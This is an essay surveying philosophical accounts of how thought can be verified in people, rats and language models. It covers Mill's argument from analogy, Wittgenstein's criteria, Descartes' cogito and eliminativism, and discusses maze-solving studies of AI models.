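# Whether Human Thought Can Be Verified, and What Follows for Animals and AI Systems

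## What a thought is and what verifying one would mean

Verifying a thought means showing that a person, an animal or a machine has the thought attributed to it. Philosophers have mostly considered this problem in other people. Each person seems to know their own thinking in a way that nobody else can, so how does anyone know that others think, or what they are thinking? Psychologists face the same question about animals, and it also arises for machines such as computers. In a discussion of chess programs and other problem-solving machines, the American psychologist B. F. Skinner wrote in *Contingencies of Reinforcement* (1969) that "the real question is not whether machines think but whether men do".

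Skinner was questioning whether thoughts explain actions, not joking about human stupidity or doubting that other people have minds. As a behaviourist, he wanted to explain what people and animals do by their surroundings and the consequences of their earlier actions, relations he called contingencies of reinforcement. He argued that explaining an action by a thought puts a little man inside the big one. The little man remembers and decides much as the big one does, so his behaviour needs explaining too. Skinner therefore found a thinking machine no more mysterious than a thinking person, and he expected an analysis of contingencies to resolve both mysteries. He expected physiologists to find out what goes on inside people once psychologists had described behaviour well enough to tell them what to look for.

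In one of Skinner's examples, two men walk from Grand Central Terminal to Central Park in New York. One knows the city and the other follows a map. They may take the same streets, but for different "reasons" (the quotation marks are Skinner's). At each corner, the first man keeps going because the new street leads toward the park, and the second because it matches the map. Skinner attributed the difference to what had reinforced each man's behaviour. Most people would say the men had different thoughts. On either description, an observer could not tell the difference from the route alone.

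Researchers can study the same difficulty using a maze. Suppose a person, a rat and a language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text) each come to a fork and choose the left-hand passage, which is the way out. For each, we can ask whether it thought at all, what it thought, and whether that thought caused it to go left.

### What counts as a thought

A thought is a mental state or episode with a content that can be true, false, fulfilled or unfulfilled. Suppose a woman walking through a maze judges that the left passage leads out. Her judgement is a thought, and the layout of the maze makes it true or false. Her intention to go left is also a thought, but it is fulfilled or unfulfilled rather than true or false. Philosophers call states such as believing, wanting and intending propositional attitudes, because each relates somebody to a proposition, which is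 roughly what a sentence expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A an attitude and P a proposition. An attribution, the claim that a given being has a given thought, specifies all three and can be wrong about any of them. For example, an onlooker may say that the walker believes the left passage leads out when she only hopes that it does.

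A standing belief is a thought that a person can hold without having it in mind. In the encyclopedia's example, Harry believes all year round that plaid ties are hideous, but the judgement crosses his mind only now and then. Someone who has known the maze since childhood also has a standing belief that the exit is to the left. Proving that the person holds this belief would not show whether they thought about the exit at the fork or simply walked.

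Inner speech often accompanies thought, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Skinner observed that a man who recites by rote a passage in an unknown language does not mean what he says, any more than a tape recorder does, and reciting it silently would not change that. Words can also be more exact than the thought they express. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) imagined a diner who orders baked beans and hears the waiter reply, "Yes sir. How many?" The diner wanted beans, but no particular number of them. A language in which orders had to include a number would make the desire look more definite than it was.

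Thought is also distinct from feelings and conscious experience. A pang of unease at the fork is neither true nor false, though it may come with a thought that can be, such as that the left passage is a dead end. Seeing the glare of a lamp on the wall is an experience but not a judgement. Information can also affect people who are not conscious of it. Psychologists call it implicit memory when someone who cannot recall a list of word pairs still learns the list more easily the second time. Whether the retained information counts as a belief is a further question.

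Intelligent behaviour is not the same as thought. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that align with the Earth's field. In the northern hemisphere the magnets guide them downward, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. This behaviour serves them well, but the philosopher Fred Dretske denied that the bacteria have full-fledged beliefs, because they do not learn by association and lack the integrated set of inner indicators that he thought belief requires. Thought can also occur without any behaviour that reveals it. A Muscovite who believed in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason to act as if he did not.

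### What would make an attribution true

Suppose somebody says that the person, the rat and the model each believed the left passage led out. Some philosophers hold that there are no beliefs, and so that nothing could make this claim true. Those who accept beliefs disagree mainly about whether its truth depends on behaviour, on the mechanism that produces the behaviour, or on how well the behaviour can be predicted by attributing beliefs.

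Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as someone who believes it would. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, gives the example of believing that there is beer in the fridge. Someone who believes this will go to the fridge when they want a beer, say yes if asked whether there is any, and show surprise if the shelf is empty, whatever mechanism produces these responses. Older versions of the view counted only outward behaviour, which was a problem because behaviour also depends on desires. A person who expects rain, for example, takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry. Schwitzgebel therefore also counts private reactions, such as feeling surprised or drawing a conclusion. He also allows that a person may only partly fit the pattern for a belief. On this view, a man who sincerely says that women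 and men are equally intelligent, but feels surprised when a woman makes a clever remark, is an in-between case, and there need not be a hidden fact about what he really believes.

Representationalists hold that having a thought requires an inner state that carries its content and is available to steer reasoning and action. In Jerry Fodor's version, minds work with sentences in an inner "language of thought", somewhat as a computer manipulates sentences in machine language. Others think the inner states can be more like maps, which suits a maze, since moving one wall on a map changes many distances and directions at once. The view readily explains how a belief causes an action, because the stored state causes it. But people seem to believe more than they could store. Anyone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on forever.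 Representationalists commonly reply that the extra beliefs are implicit, meaning that the person can swiftly derive them from a stored one. Swiftness is a matter of degree, however, so this account too draws no sharp line between what a person believes and what they don't.

Dennett defines belief in terms of prediction. We can predict what a thing will do from its physics or, as with an alarm clock, from its design. We can also take what Dennett calls the intentional stance: treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in abundance is a believer, and it believes whatever the most predictive interpretation assigns to it. He excludes a lectern because the stance adds nothing there. We could "predict" that it will stay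 put because it wants to remain at the centre of the civilised world, but we already knew that it would not move. The stance adds a great deal when applied to people. Dennett argues that Martians who could calculate every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone would still miss something real if they did not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. He treats the difference between a thermostat and a person as one of degree, though a very great one, and accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess program would have beliefs.

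The evidence an investigator needs depends on which account of thought they accept. A dispositionalist needs many observations under varied conditions, such as whether the walker is surprised when the left passage is blocked or the exit is moved. A single question on a form is not enough, and Schwitzgebel faults psychologists' questionnaires for this reason, because they record what people say and not how they generally act. A representationalist needs to find the inner state that stands for the exit and show that altering it changes the walker's choice. A follower of Dennett writes down predictions in advance and compares them with those of a simpler hypothesis, such as "it always turns left".

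These accounts can give different verdicts on whether something has a belief. The encyclopedia describes Rudolfo, an imaginary alien of unknown construction who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. On the dispositional account and on Dennett's, Rudolfo plainly has beliefs about tax returns. A strict representationalist can't say whether he does until somebody looks inside him. The same literature describes a chess-playing computer that almost always tries to bring its queen out early, although its program contains no instruction to do so and none that quickly implies it. Dennett regarded the pattern in human behaviour as established "beyond skepticism", but he regarded a matching pattern in the brain as a hypothesis, which he expected to prove correct in some form.

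### A person, a rat and a language model at the fork

People ordinarily rely on what the person says about why she went left, but her behavior can also provide evidence. People and rodents that are unsure at a junction tend to stop and look back and forth between the paths, which psychologists call vicarious trial and error. *Humans account for cognitive costs when finding shortcuts* measured this in people by logging each time a participant stopped and looked around. Suppose the person stops, looks both ways, goes left and explains that she remembered a fountain by the exit. On any of the accounts, this is good evidence that she thought and of what she thought. It is weaker evidence that the thought caused her to go left, because she might have turned from habit and given the same explanation afterwards. Testing this would require changing her belief, perhaps by telling her beforehand that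 the fountain had moved, and seeing whether she still went left.

Rats can't explain their choices, but they sometimes pause and look from side to side before making one. According to *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, the psychologist Edward Tolman reported that these head movements became more frequent while rats were learning to tell a black curtain from a white one, and less frequent once they had mastered the task. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* adds that the pausing goes away when a simple routine, such as always turning left at a given cue, is enough. Place cells, which are neurons in the hippocampus, usually fire when the animal is in one particular spot. The researchers Johnson and Redish recorded groups of them while rats ran a maze of linked T-junctions. At the junction where a mistake had the greatest consequences,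 the cells fired in sequence for places ahead of the rat, along the alternative routes, while the rat was looking from side to side. *The hippocampus and exploration* describes how this out-of-place firing was coordinated across the whole group of cells, so the researchers could decode positions from it.

This is close to what a representationalist requires, which is evidence of an inner state about a place where the rat is not. It suggests what the rat was thinking of, but it is much less clear whether the rat thought that food was there, that the place was worth a try, or only that the passage existed. The evidence for a causal link is weaker still. *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms* points out how little anyone knows about the mechanism that ties an expectation to a particular action. Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues (2016), in *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious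 trial and error*, also describe the sweeps as arising early in learning and disappearing soon after, as deliberate choice gives way to habit. The same rat may therefore deliberate before a turn early in learning and later make that turn out of habit.

A language model can leave a written record of its steps. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave models pictures of mazes and asked for the shortest path. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 96 of 100 with a budget for intermediate reasoning and 15 without one. Even without reasoning, it solved all eight of the empty or nearly empty mazes, so it could evidently locate the start and the goal but had trouble with walls. Models typically turned the picture into a grid of text and then listed paths step by step, even when instructed not to. Rodríguez Salgado concludes that high scores do not imply human-like spatial understanding. That is fair,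 but it concerns how the models solved the mazes. A person who numbered the squares and checked every route on paper would also be slow, but would still be thinking.

The jump from 15 to 96 shows that the reasoning made a difference, but it is harder to say whether its meaning did. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) discusses models trained to imitate the steps of A\*, a standard path-finding algorithm. Because A\* follows strict rules, a program can check every written step. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) used such a checker on models trained with 50,000 maze problems and their worked solutions. Models trained only on correct steps can still produce invalid ones, and *Stop Anthropomorphizing* suggests that a consistent pattern in the training text may help them, rather than the meaning of the steps.

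Those are narrow models, and the finding may not carry over to GPT-5.5. One of Rodríguez Salgado's results suggests otherwise. When he supplied the correct text grid, the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 31% to 90%. So the grid's content affected the route, at least when the grid came from outside. A closer test would be to alter a wall in a grid the model had written itself and see whether the route changed to match. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) included a condition in which models gave the path first and explained it afterwards, so the explanation could not have caused the path.

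### Which doubt, and how much proof

All of this assumes that people think, which a sceptic can doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* reports the philosopher Anita Avramides's distinction between a "thin" and a "thick" sceptical problem. The thin problem, which everybody deals with daily, arises because people are sometimes wrong about what someone else is thinking or feeling. The thick problem supposes that an evil demon or a mad scientist has arranged for everyone else to be an automaton that moves as people do but has no thoughts. *Notes to Other Minds* records the image that writers on the subject quote most, in which Descartes looks from his window at men crossing the street and asks whether he sees more than hats and coats that could conceal machines.

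Radical doubt is doubt about whether any being other than oneself has a mind at all. Nothing observed at the fork can settle it, because an ideal automaton would also pause, look both ways and mention the fountain. Philosophers have responded to this doubt with general arguments, from analogy and from best explanation, rather than with experiments on particular people. Ordinary doubt is about what a particular being thinks, or whether it has some particular kind of thought. Someone who is sure that people think but wonders whether GPT-5.5 has any beliefs about the maze is in ordinary doubt, because evidence about GPT-5.5 could change their mind.

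Settling whether other people have minds may do little to settle what they are thinking. The philosopher Nathalie Duddington held that people perceive directly that others have minds, but *Duddington and Our Awareness of Others Minds* (2025) stresses how much she thought this left unknown. Perceiving a mind does not reveal its thoughts, just as perceiving a table does not reveal its molecules. Someone can be fully convinced that the walker has a mind and still have no idea whether she turned left by habit.

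Verifying a thought also requires choosing how much proof is enough. Certainty would require ruling out every alternative, including the demon, and philosophers often accept that nobody can be certain other minds exist. By that standard, we can't verify thought in the person, the rat or the model. Anyone who demands certainty about the model but accepts the person's word is applying different standards. A less demanding standard is good evidence, which requires the attribution to be better supported than its rivals, such as habit or an explanation made up afterwards. This standard can give different results for the person, the rat and the model, and for the novice rat and the experienced one.

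The remaining standard is an agreed test, where people settle beforehand what will count. Researchers often use such tests. In the study of human shortcuts, people counted as looking around if they turned more than ten degrees per frame while stopped. Rodríguez Salgado counted a maze as solved only if the model's answer correctly stated whether the goal was reachable, gave the right length and included an exact shortest path. Such rules make results easy to repeat, but passing a test shows thought only if people have agreed that passing it is what thought amounts to. Ludwig Wittgenstein drew a related contrast between symptoms, which support a hypothesis, and criteria, which are part of how a word is used. A dispositionalist could accept that a rich enough set of behavioural tests settles what the walker believes, but a representationalist could not, because they treat behaviour as only a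 symptom of what is inside.

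## How people know that other people think

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid held that nobody needs an argument for believing that other people think. He counted the belief among the principles that guide human perception and that no one can prove. He also warned that philosophers who start from the contents of their own minds, as Descartes did, will end in solipsism, the view that one is alone in the universe. John Stuart Mill started there too, but tried to avoid solipsism by argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, much of the twentieth-century debate about other minds was a reaction to the argument he published in 1865.

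### Mill's argument from analogy

Mill asked what evidence he had that "the walking and speaking figures which I see and hear" had sensations and thoughts. He began with how his own feelings fit between what happens to his body and what his body then does. Suppose he burns his hand, feels pain and cries out. In steps, his argument runs:

1. In Mill's own case, changes in his body cause feelings, and the feelings cause behaviour.
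2. In his own case, the bodily changes would not produce the behaviour without the feelings in between.
3. In other people he can observe the bodily changes and the behaviour, but nothing in between.
4. The behaviour follows the bodily changes as regularly in other people as it does in him.
5. So something must connect the two in other people as well. Either it is like what he finds in himself, or other people are automatons.
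6. If he supposes that it is like what he finds in himself, a single rule covers his own case and everyone else's, so that is what he should suppose.

Mill compared the last step to Newton's reasoning about gravity. Newton had shown that the force that brings down an apple would also keep the planets in their orbits, so nobody needed to suppose another force. He had not proved that no other force could do it. Mill was therefore offering good evidence rather than certainty.

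Step 2 is too strong. The philosopher Alec Hyslop, who defends a version of the argument, points out that people don't find a mental state behind everything they do. A weaker premise, that thoughts and feelings lie behind much of what Mill does, may still support the conclusion that other people think. But it can't show that the woman in the maze was thinking when she turned left, because Mill presumably turned some corners without thinking.

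### An uncheckable conclusion from a single case

The philosopher John Wisdom compared Mill's reasoning to hearing a clatter of cups, seeing lights behind the blinds and concluding that the people across the street are having tea. A doubter could cross the street to check, but nobody can enter another mind, and Wisdom thought that we don't even know what doing so would be like. A. J. Ayer added that telepathy would not help, because a telepath who felt another man's anger would only be feeling anger of his own. *PASS symposium on Other Minds* (2003), an MIT seminar handout, suggests that belief may differ from pain here, since other people can share a woman's belief but not her toothache. Sharing her belief, however, would not tell them that she holds it.

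Ayer once wrote that "no argument can render probable a completely unverifiable hypothesis". If so, Mill's argument fails however many similarities he lists. Ayer tried to avoid this by treating statements about other people's minds as statements about their behaviour, and statements about one's own mind as reports of private sensations. But then a woman who says "I am in pain" and the friend who hears her would understand different things by the same sentence. *PASS symposium on Other Minds* records that Ayer later accepted that the position was incoherent.

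Hyslop and Frank Jackson gave a better answer in 1972. A check that could confirm a conclusion could also refute it, so any support the argument gained from the chance of confirmation would be cancelled by the chance of refutation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Carl Wellman with another reply, that the possibility of getting more evidence can't change how good the present evidence is. The lights and the cups are just as good evidence of tea when the street is flooded and nobody can cross to check. People can therefore have good evidence for a conclusion they can't check, though they can't be certain of it.

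Wisdom noticed that the tea argument would not persuade anyone who had never left their own house, since they could not know what goes on in other houses. Everyone is in roughly that position with minds, because each person has experienced only their own. John Dupré, whom Benham quotes, said that an induction from one case to billions is "hardly deserving of the title 'argument'". Ayer replied that a person has observed thousands of connections between their own mental states and their own behaviour, in varied circumstances. Hyslop and Jackson thought this missed the difficulty, because thousands of observations of oneself show that much behaviour of a certain kind goes with mental states, which could be true even if some human bodies had no mental states. In a 1977 paper whose abstract is on PhilArchive, Richard Sikora similarly said that there are innumerable observations if the conclusion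 is that certain experiences go with other bodies, but only one if the conclusion is that there are other minds.

Hyslop and Jackson accepted that the argument rests on one case but denied that this ruins it. More cases help establish that one thing causes another, but a single case is enough if it can establish the causal link. They believed that people can establish from their own experience that mental states cause behaviour.

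Hyslop later decided that this was the wrong causal link. Inferring a stranger's pain from a groan requires assuming that like effects have like causes, and they often don't. A smoke alarm may go off because of a fire or steam from the shower. In 1995 he appealed instead to the principle that like causes have like effects. If certain states of his brain cause him to think, the same states in another person's brain will cause that person to think. The principle is sound, but applying it takes some knowledge of which similarities matter. Few people have seen a scan of their own brain, let alone matched it to their thoughts, and no two brains are exactly alike.

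Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, gave a reason to expect the relevant likeness. He compared two minds to two urns of coloured balls. If the contents of the urns are independent, drawing a thousand balls from one tells you nothing about the other. If they are related, even one ball may be informative. So the question is whether one person's mental states are correlated with another's, and common ancestry is a reason to think that they are. Let M be a mental state that produces some behaviour, and let A be a different inner mechanism that could produce the same behaviour. Sober argued that for related individuals:

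Pr(Self has M | Other has M) > Pr(Self has M | Other has A)

In words, one is more likely to find M in oneself if the other individual has M than if the other has A, so finding it is evidence that the other has M too. The inequality follows if descendants tend to resemble their ancestors more than chance would predict, if no outcome is certain or impossible, and if lineages evolve independently after they split. The inequality doesn't measure the strength of the evidence, which may be slight.

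Shared ancestry is better evidence that other people think than of what they think. In Sober's examples, it is sensible to suppose that other people drink water because they are thirsty, but silly to suppose that everyone on State Street at lunchtime is there because they crave spicy food. Other common causes can be evidence of particular thoughts. Two students of the same teacher are likely to share some beliefs, and so are two walkers who studied the same map of the maze.

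Analogy can therefore provide good evidence about other people. The evidence is weaker for animals, especially those whose ancestry and brains are more distant from ours. In Sober's view, analogy gives no support for attributing minds to extraterrestrials that evolved separately, and arguably none for attributing them to computers. Anyone investigating whether extraterrestrials or computers think has to start from their behavior.

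### Thought as the best explanation of behaviour

Robert Pargetter doubted that anyone could show, without begging the question, that the differences between people were irrelevant to an analogy between them. In 1984 he argued instead that people could believe in other minds for the same reason that scientists believe in electrons, which they can't see but which explain things they can see. Stemmer (1987), in *The Hypothesis of Other Minds*, describes Pargetter's example of a man with a deep cut in his hand, who clutches it, turns pale, groans and says that it hurts. Pargetter held that the best explanation is that the man is in pain. One could argue in the same way about the woman in the maze. A belief that the exit is by the fountain would explain why she goes left, mentions the fountain and looks surprised to find a wall.

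Other minds are the best explanation of people's behaviour only if the rival explanations are worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three rivals that Pargetter dismissed as implausible: God works other people like puppets, only the observer's behaviour has mental causes, or other people's mental states are entirely different in nature from the observer's. The puppet hypothesis adds a hidden operator without predicting anything new. If only the observer's behaviour has mental causes, something else must explain why billions of other people talk and act as the observer does.

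Stemmer proposed a more serious rival explanation of behaviour, which keeps brain states and leaves out mental ones. An explanation should account for all the evidence, including what happens when people's brains change. Severing certain nerve pathways often reduces groaning, and some brain damage changes what people seem to believe. Anyone who explains behaviour by mental states must therefore include brain states as well. On Stemmer's account, an injury such as a cut causes a neurological state, which causes both the groaning and the words "I am in pain". His hypothesis predicts the same observable behaviour with fewer hidden entities, so he judged it the better explanation.

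Whether this defeats Pargetter's argument depends on whether thoughts are something more than brain states. If they are, Stemmer has a good case that they add nothing to the explanation. But if a belief about the fountain is a state of the walker's brain, as many representationalists would say, then describing that state in neurological terms does not eliminate the belief. Stemmer came close to accepting this in a note, where he allowed that people could still say the man has a pain in his hand, provided they meant the neurological state. He also applied his hypothesis to his own mind, so it does not support anyone's belief that they alone think.

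Andrew Melnyk objected in 1994 that ordinary people, who can observe only other people's outward behaviour, can't reach a belief in other minds without drawing on their own case. An observer who had never been in pain might infer that something inside a man was making him groan, but would have no reason to think that it hurt. This objection is weaker for thoughts than for pains. A belief that the exit is on the left is defined largely by what it is about and what it leads a person to do, and an observer can learn a good deal about both from outside. Hyslop would reply that anyone with a theory of what beliefs are has tested it, at least implicitly, against their own beliefs. Melnyk concluded that a complete answer might need several approaches. In one plausible combination, people get the hypothesis from their own case and the support for it from what others do.

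Pargetter also claimed that his argument could establish minds in other species, including those whose behaviour or thinking is unlike ours. The argument's form allows this because it doesn't require the creature to resemble the observer. But the rival explanations are different for other species, and some are more plausible. Nobody seriously thinks that God controls other people like puppets, whereas habit is a serious explanation of why an experienced rat turns left, and magnetism is enough to explain where magnetic bacteria swim. Pargetter's argument therefore has to be made separately for each behaviour, and it will sometimes fail.

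Resemblance matters again when the question is what kind of mind an animal has. Pargetter could dismiss the idea that other people's mental states are entirely unlike his own, but that idea is much harder to dismiss for a distant species. Sober showed that it is reasonable to dismiss it when two related species inherited a behaviour from a common ancestor. One evolutionary change can then account for the same mental cause in both, while different causes would require at least two, so the same cause is the simpler explanation. This argument does not apply if the behaviour evolved separately, which is why slave-making by ants is no evidence that ants have the motives of human slave-owners. Nor does it apply if the two species are known to produce the behaviour with different neural mechanisms. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli has questioned the use of human analogies even for chimpanzees.

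Pargetter was right that his argument applies beyond human beings, but he had less reason to expect it to succeed there. His argument can still be applied to a language model, but the argument from ancestry cannot, because a model's body and history are quite different from a person's. An investigator would have to show that attributing a belief to the model explains its answers better than the alternatives do, without counting the answers' resemblance to human ones as independent support.

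### Private language and criteria

Norman Malcolm thought that the argument from analogy starts from a mistaken assumption, that people learn what thoughts and feelings are from their own case. Matthews (1998) quotes him calling this the argument's "most fundamental error." Malcolm found it both in arguments that compare bodies, as Mill's does, and in H. H. Price's version, which compares one's own language with the sounds and signs that others produce.

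Malcolm drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument against a private language, meaning one that only its speaker could understand. Imagine that a man notices a sensation and decides to call it "S". The next day he has a sensation and calls it "S" again, but his only evidence that he has remembered correctly is that it seems so to him. Wittgenstein concluded that whatever seems right to the man will be right, and "that only means that here we can't talk about 'right'". Without a difference between using the word correctly and merely seeming to, the man has not given it a meaning. Wittgenstein required only that somebody else could check the word's use, so a person living alone, like Robinson Crusoe, can still talk to himself.

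Wittgenstein also questioned how anyone could extend a word from their own pain to another person's. One might say that the other person has the same thing one has when in pain. He compared this to explaining "five o'clock on the sun" by saying that it is the same time there as it is here when it is five o'clock. If people learned what thinking is only from themselves, they might be unable even to wonder whether others think. Mill would then be unable to understand his own conclusion, let alone prove it.

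Philosophers still dispute both arguments. Sober saw no reason why someone who had fixed the meaning of "pain" from their own experiences could not then ask whether the word applied to others. It is also possible to accept Malcolm's point and keep much of Mill's argument. Children learn words such as "believe" from other people, in conversations about what people say and do, but they can still use their own case as evidence about when a word applies. Malcolm's objection is strongest against someone who treats their own case as the source of the concept as well as the evidence.

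Wittgenstein instead treated behaviour as a criterion of mental states, not merely a symptom. Meeting a criterion does not logically guarantee that the word applies. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who understands the word "itch" understands that an itch disposes people to scratch, so scratching is evidence of itching without anyone having to discover a correlation between them. Critics replied that a convention about words can't justify inferring a person's mental state from behaviour. A person can scratch without an itch, or sound convinced of something they don't believe.

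Crispin Wright accepted some of this. He held that a person may reasonably say that Tom is in pain if Tom's behaviour meets the criteria and nothing known counts against it, but that further evidence could still show they were wrong. Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor rejected the idea that criteria were necessary. They agreed that children learn to connect mental states with behaviour as they learn to talk, but argued that children also learn to explain behaviour by thoughts and feelings. Stanley Cavell held that criteria determine what counts as pain but cannot settle whether another person really feels it.

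Of all these routes, the appeal to criteria comes closest to an agreed test, so it is useful where people share a practice of describing one another and much less so elsewhere. An unfamiliar animal may do nothing that people recognise as a sign of doubt or conviction. A language model can produce the words of a convinced person without having a face or body, or showing any of the other behaviour that usually goes with those words.

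### Seeing what other people think

John McDowell denied that people must always infer what others feel from their behaviour. He held that one can "literally perceive" in another person's face or behaviour that they are in pain. The usual objection is that a good actor and a person in pain can look the same, so an observer sees only what the two have in common and must infer the rest. McDowell rejected this conclusion. On his view, behaviour either expresses pain or only appears to, and when it does express pain, the observer sees something that could not have been there without the pain. Observers sometimes make mistakes because their ability to recognise pain is fallible, but this doesn't mean that they only ever see the appearance of pain.

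According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McDowell believed that this gives people knowledge that sceptical arguments can't undermine. Of these accounts, his is meant to meet the strongest standard, but a person can't use it to check a doubtful case. Someone watching a skilled actor pretend to be in pain may be just as convinced as someone watching a person who is in pain. McDowell can explain what the second observer knows, but he gives neither observer a way to tell whether the pain is real.

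Fred Dretske agreed that nobody sees another person's anger, but argued that people can see that someone is angry, just as they can see that a metal rod is hot without seeing the heat. For Sally to see that Tom is angry, conditions must be such that he would not look angry to her unless he was. Tom's wife may meet this requirement when a stranger would not, because she knows how he behaves. Dretske's standard is reliability, which falls well short of certainty. He did not try to show that Tom has a mind. He thought that people can know what others think and feel, but presuppose that others think and feel at all. Alan Turing appealed to a similar presumption when he remarked that people politely assume that everyone thinks.

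Quassim Cassam wanted to remove the presupposition. He accepted Dretske's distinction between seeing someone's anger and seeing that they are angry, but agreed with McDowell that behaviour reveals a state of mind. On his view, Sally can know both that Tom is angry and that he has thoughts and feelings. Hyslop doubts that this avoids the old argument. He suspects that Sally must at some point rely on her own experience of anger to treat Tom's red face as evidence that he is angry.

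Anger is an easy example because it often shows, whereas the judgement that the left passage leads out usually doesn't. A friend might see from the walker's face that she has worked something out, but have to ask her what it is. *PASS symposium on Other Minds* reports that J. L. Austin gave a person's own statement a special place in such cases and held that we are entitled to believe what people tell us unless we have a particular reason not to. On this view, the friend can learn what the walker thinks without first proving that she has a mind.

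Perceptual accounts can extend to animals if observers learn to read the animals reliably. A dog's owner may be able to see that it wants to go out when a visitor sees only a dog by a door. But Dretske's account will not help someone who doubts that dogs have wants, because it presupposes that they do. Similarly, an experienced user might learn to predict a language model's mistakes from the way it phrases an answer, but Dretske's account would not give the user evidence that the model thinks.

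## Whether people can be sure of their own thoughts

The friend who asks the walker what she is thinking assumes that the walker knows. Mill assumed the same about himself, since his argument began with connections he had noticed between his own feelings and behaviour. If people are often wrong about their own thoughts, their reports are weaker evidence than they seem, and so are the connections Mill noticed in himself.

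Introspection is the philosophical term for the special way people know their own minds. Someone who learns that she is angry by seeing her face in a mirror has not introspected, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection*, because anyone else could learn it the same way. Introspection also covers only what is going on now or has just happened, so a man may remember that he thought about Montaigne on yesterday's walk, but he can't introspect it. Much of what the mind does in the present can't be introspected either, such as how people pick out the separate sounds in a spoken word.

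### "I think" or "there is thinking"

In his *Meditations* (1641), Descartes looked for a belief he could be sure of even if a powerful deceiver were trying to mislead him about everything. The sky, the earth and his own body might be illusions. But Descartes had to exist to be deceived, so he concluded that "I am, I exist" was true whenever he thought it. Philosophers call this argument the cogito, after its better-known Latin version, *cogito ergo sum* ("I think, therefore I am").

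The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology* explains the narrow limits of this certainty. The walker can be certain that she is thinking now, but not that her friend is thinking, or that she herself was thinking last Tuesday, since she may be dreaming that she remembers it. She can't infer that she exists from the fact that she is walking, because she may only be dreaming that she has legs, though she could infer it from the fact that she seems to be walking. Her present thinking is different because doubting is a kind of thinking, so she can't doubt that she is thinking without thinking.

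The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* reports that most commentators accept both "I am thinking" and "I exist" as beyond doubt. They disagree about why. The eighteenth-century German physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg thought that Descartes had claimed too much. Introspection shows people only that sensations and thoughts exist, he wrote, so "It thinks, we should say, just as we say, it lightnings". Nobody supposes that something does the lightning. Bertrand Russell likewise argued in the twentieth century that Descartes should have started from "there are thoughts", because the word "I" is grammatically convenient but does not describe anything Descartes had found.

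Merlo, in *A defence of Lichtenberg*, locates the disagreement in a version of the cogito by the philosopher Christopher Peacocke:

1. Descartes engages in a particular conscious thinking.
2. He judges "I am thinking".
3. He infers "I exist".

Lichtenberg objects to the move from 1 to 2. One defence of the move, which goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege, is that there can't be a thought without someone who has it. McGinn, in *The Cogito*, sympathises with this defence but notes that it shows only that someone is thinking, whereas Descartes concluded that *he* was. Another defence appeals to what experience is like. When a woman is in pain, the pain already feels like hers, and she does not seem to come across it and then wonder whose it is.

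Peacocke (2012), in *Descartes Defended*, relies instead on what it takes to have the concept of thinking. He argues that people who have the concept treat their own conscious thinking as a conclusive reason to judge "I am thinking", so Descartes was entitled to make that judgment. Merlo answers with an imaginary community of "poliselfists", who believe that every human brain supports several selves that think together, as several premises can together imply a conclusion that none of them implies alone. A poliselfist introspects the same thinking that Descartes did and judges "We are thinking". Merlo argues that poliselfists fully understand "I" and "thinks", and disagree with everyone else only about how many selves there are. If so, the step to "I am thinking" depends on an assumption about selves that introspection can't supply.

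Merlo's defence of Lichtenberg is conditional. It leaves aside whether people are aware of a self in their experience, because philosophers on both sides can cite only their own impressions. Someone who is sure they find a self there can therefore reject the argument, though they will have trouble persuading anyone who isn't.

Lichtenberg may have meant something more modest. In *Lichtenberg's Point*, Hennig reads him as saying that people often have thoughts they did nothing to produce. That would not undermine the cogito, because Descartes never claimed that he actively produced all his thoughts. *Descartes' Flash of Insight* stresses that even when Descartes considered a deceiver putting thoughts into him, he was still the one examining them.

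Everyone in this dispute accepts that thinking is going on. If Lichtenberg is right, Descartes cannot be certain who is doing it. But even if the cogito works perfectly, it does not tell the walker what she thinks. She can sometimes be certain of that too, though the certainty is of little use. If she says silently to herself "I am saying to myself in silent inner speech, 'haecceities of applesauce'" (the encyclopedia's example), she is right, because saying it makes it true. Saying "I believe that the exit is on the left" does not make it true that she believes it, since she might say it only to keep her spirits up.

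### Churchland's case against beliefs

The philosopher Paul Churchland thought she could be wrong about this more drastically, because she may have no beliefs at all. His view, eliminativism, would eliminate beliefs from the scientific account of people. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), he argued that everyday talk about beliefs and desires is a theory, which philosophers call folk psychology. One of its rules is that someone who wants to get out, and believes that the exit is on the left, will go left if nothing stops them. "Belief" means whatever plays the part of belief in such rules, so if the rules are badly wrong, there are no beliefs. In the same way, there is no phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off.

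Churchland thought that folk psychology was a poor theory because it explained almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, learning or how a child can hit a moving car with a snowball, and had hardly improved since the ancient Greeks. Physics, chemistry and biology have come to fit together, but he thought neuroscientists were unlikely to find anything in the brain that matched the sentence-like states of folk psychology. He was not persuaded by people who defended the theory by saying that they could observe their own beliefs through introspection. In *Matter and Consciousness* (1984), he compared them to a medieval villager who insists that he can see witches. The villager does see somebody, but he uses a false theory to describe her.

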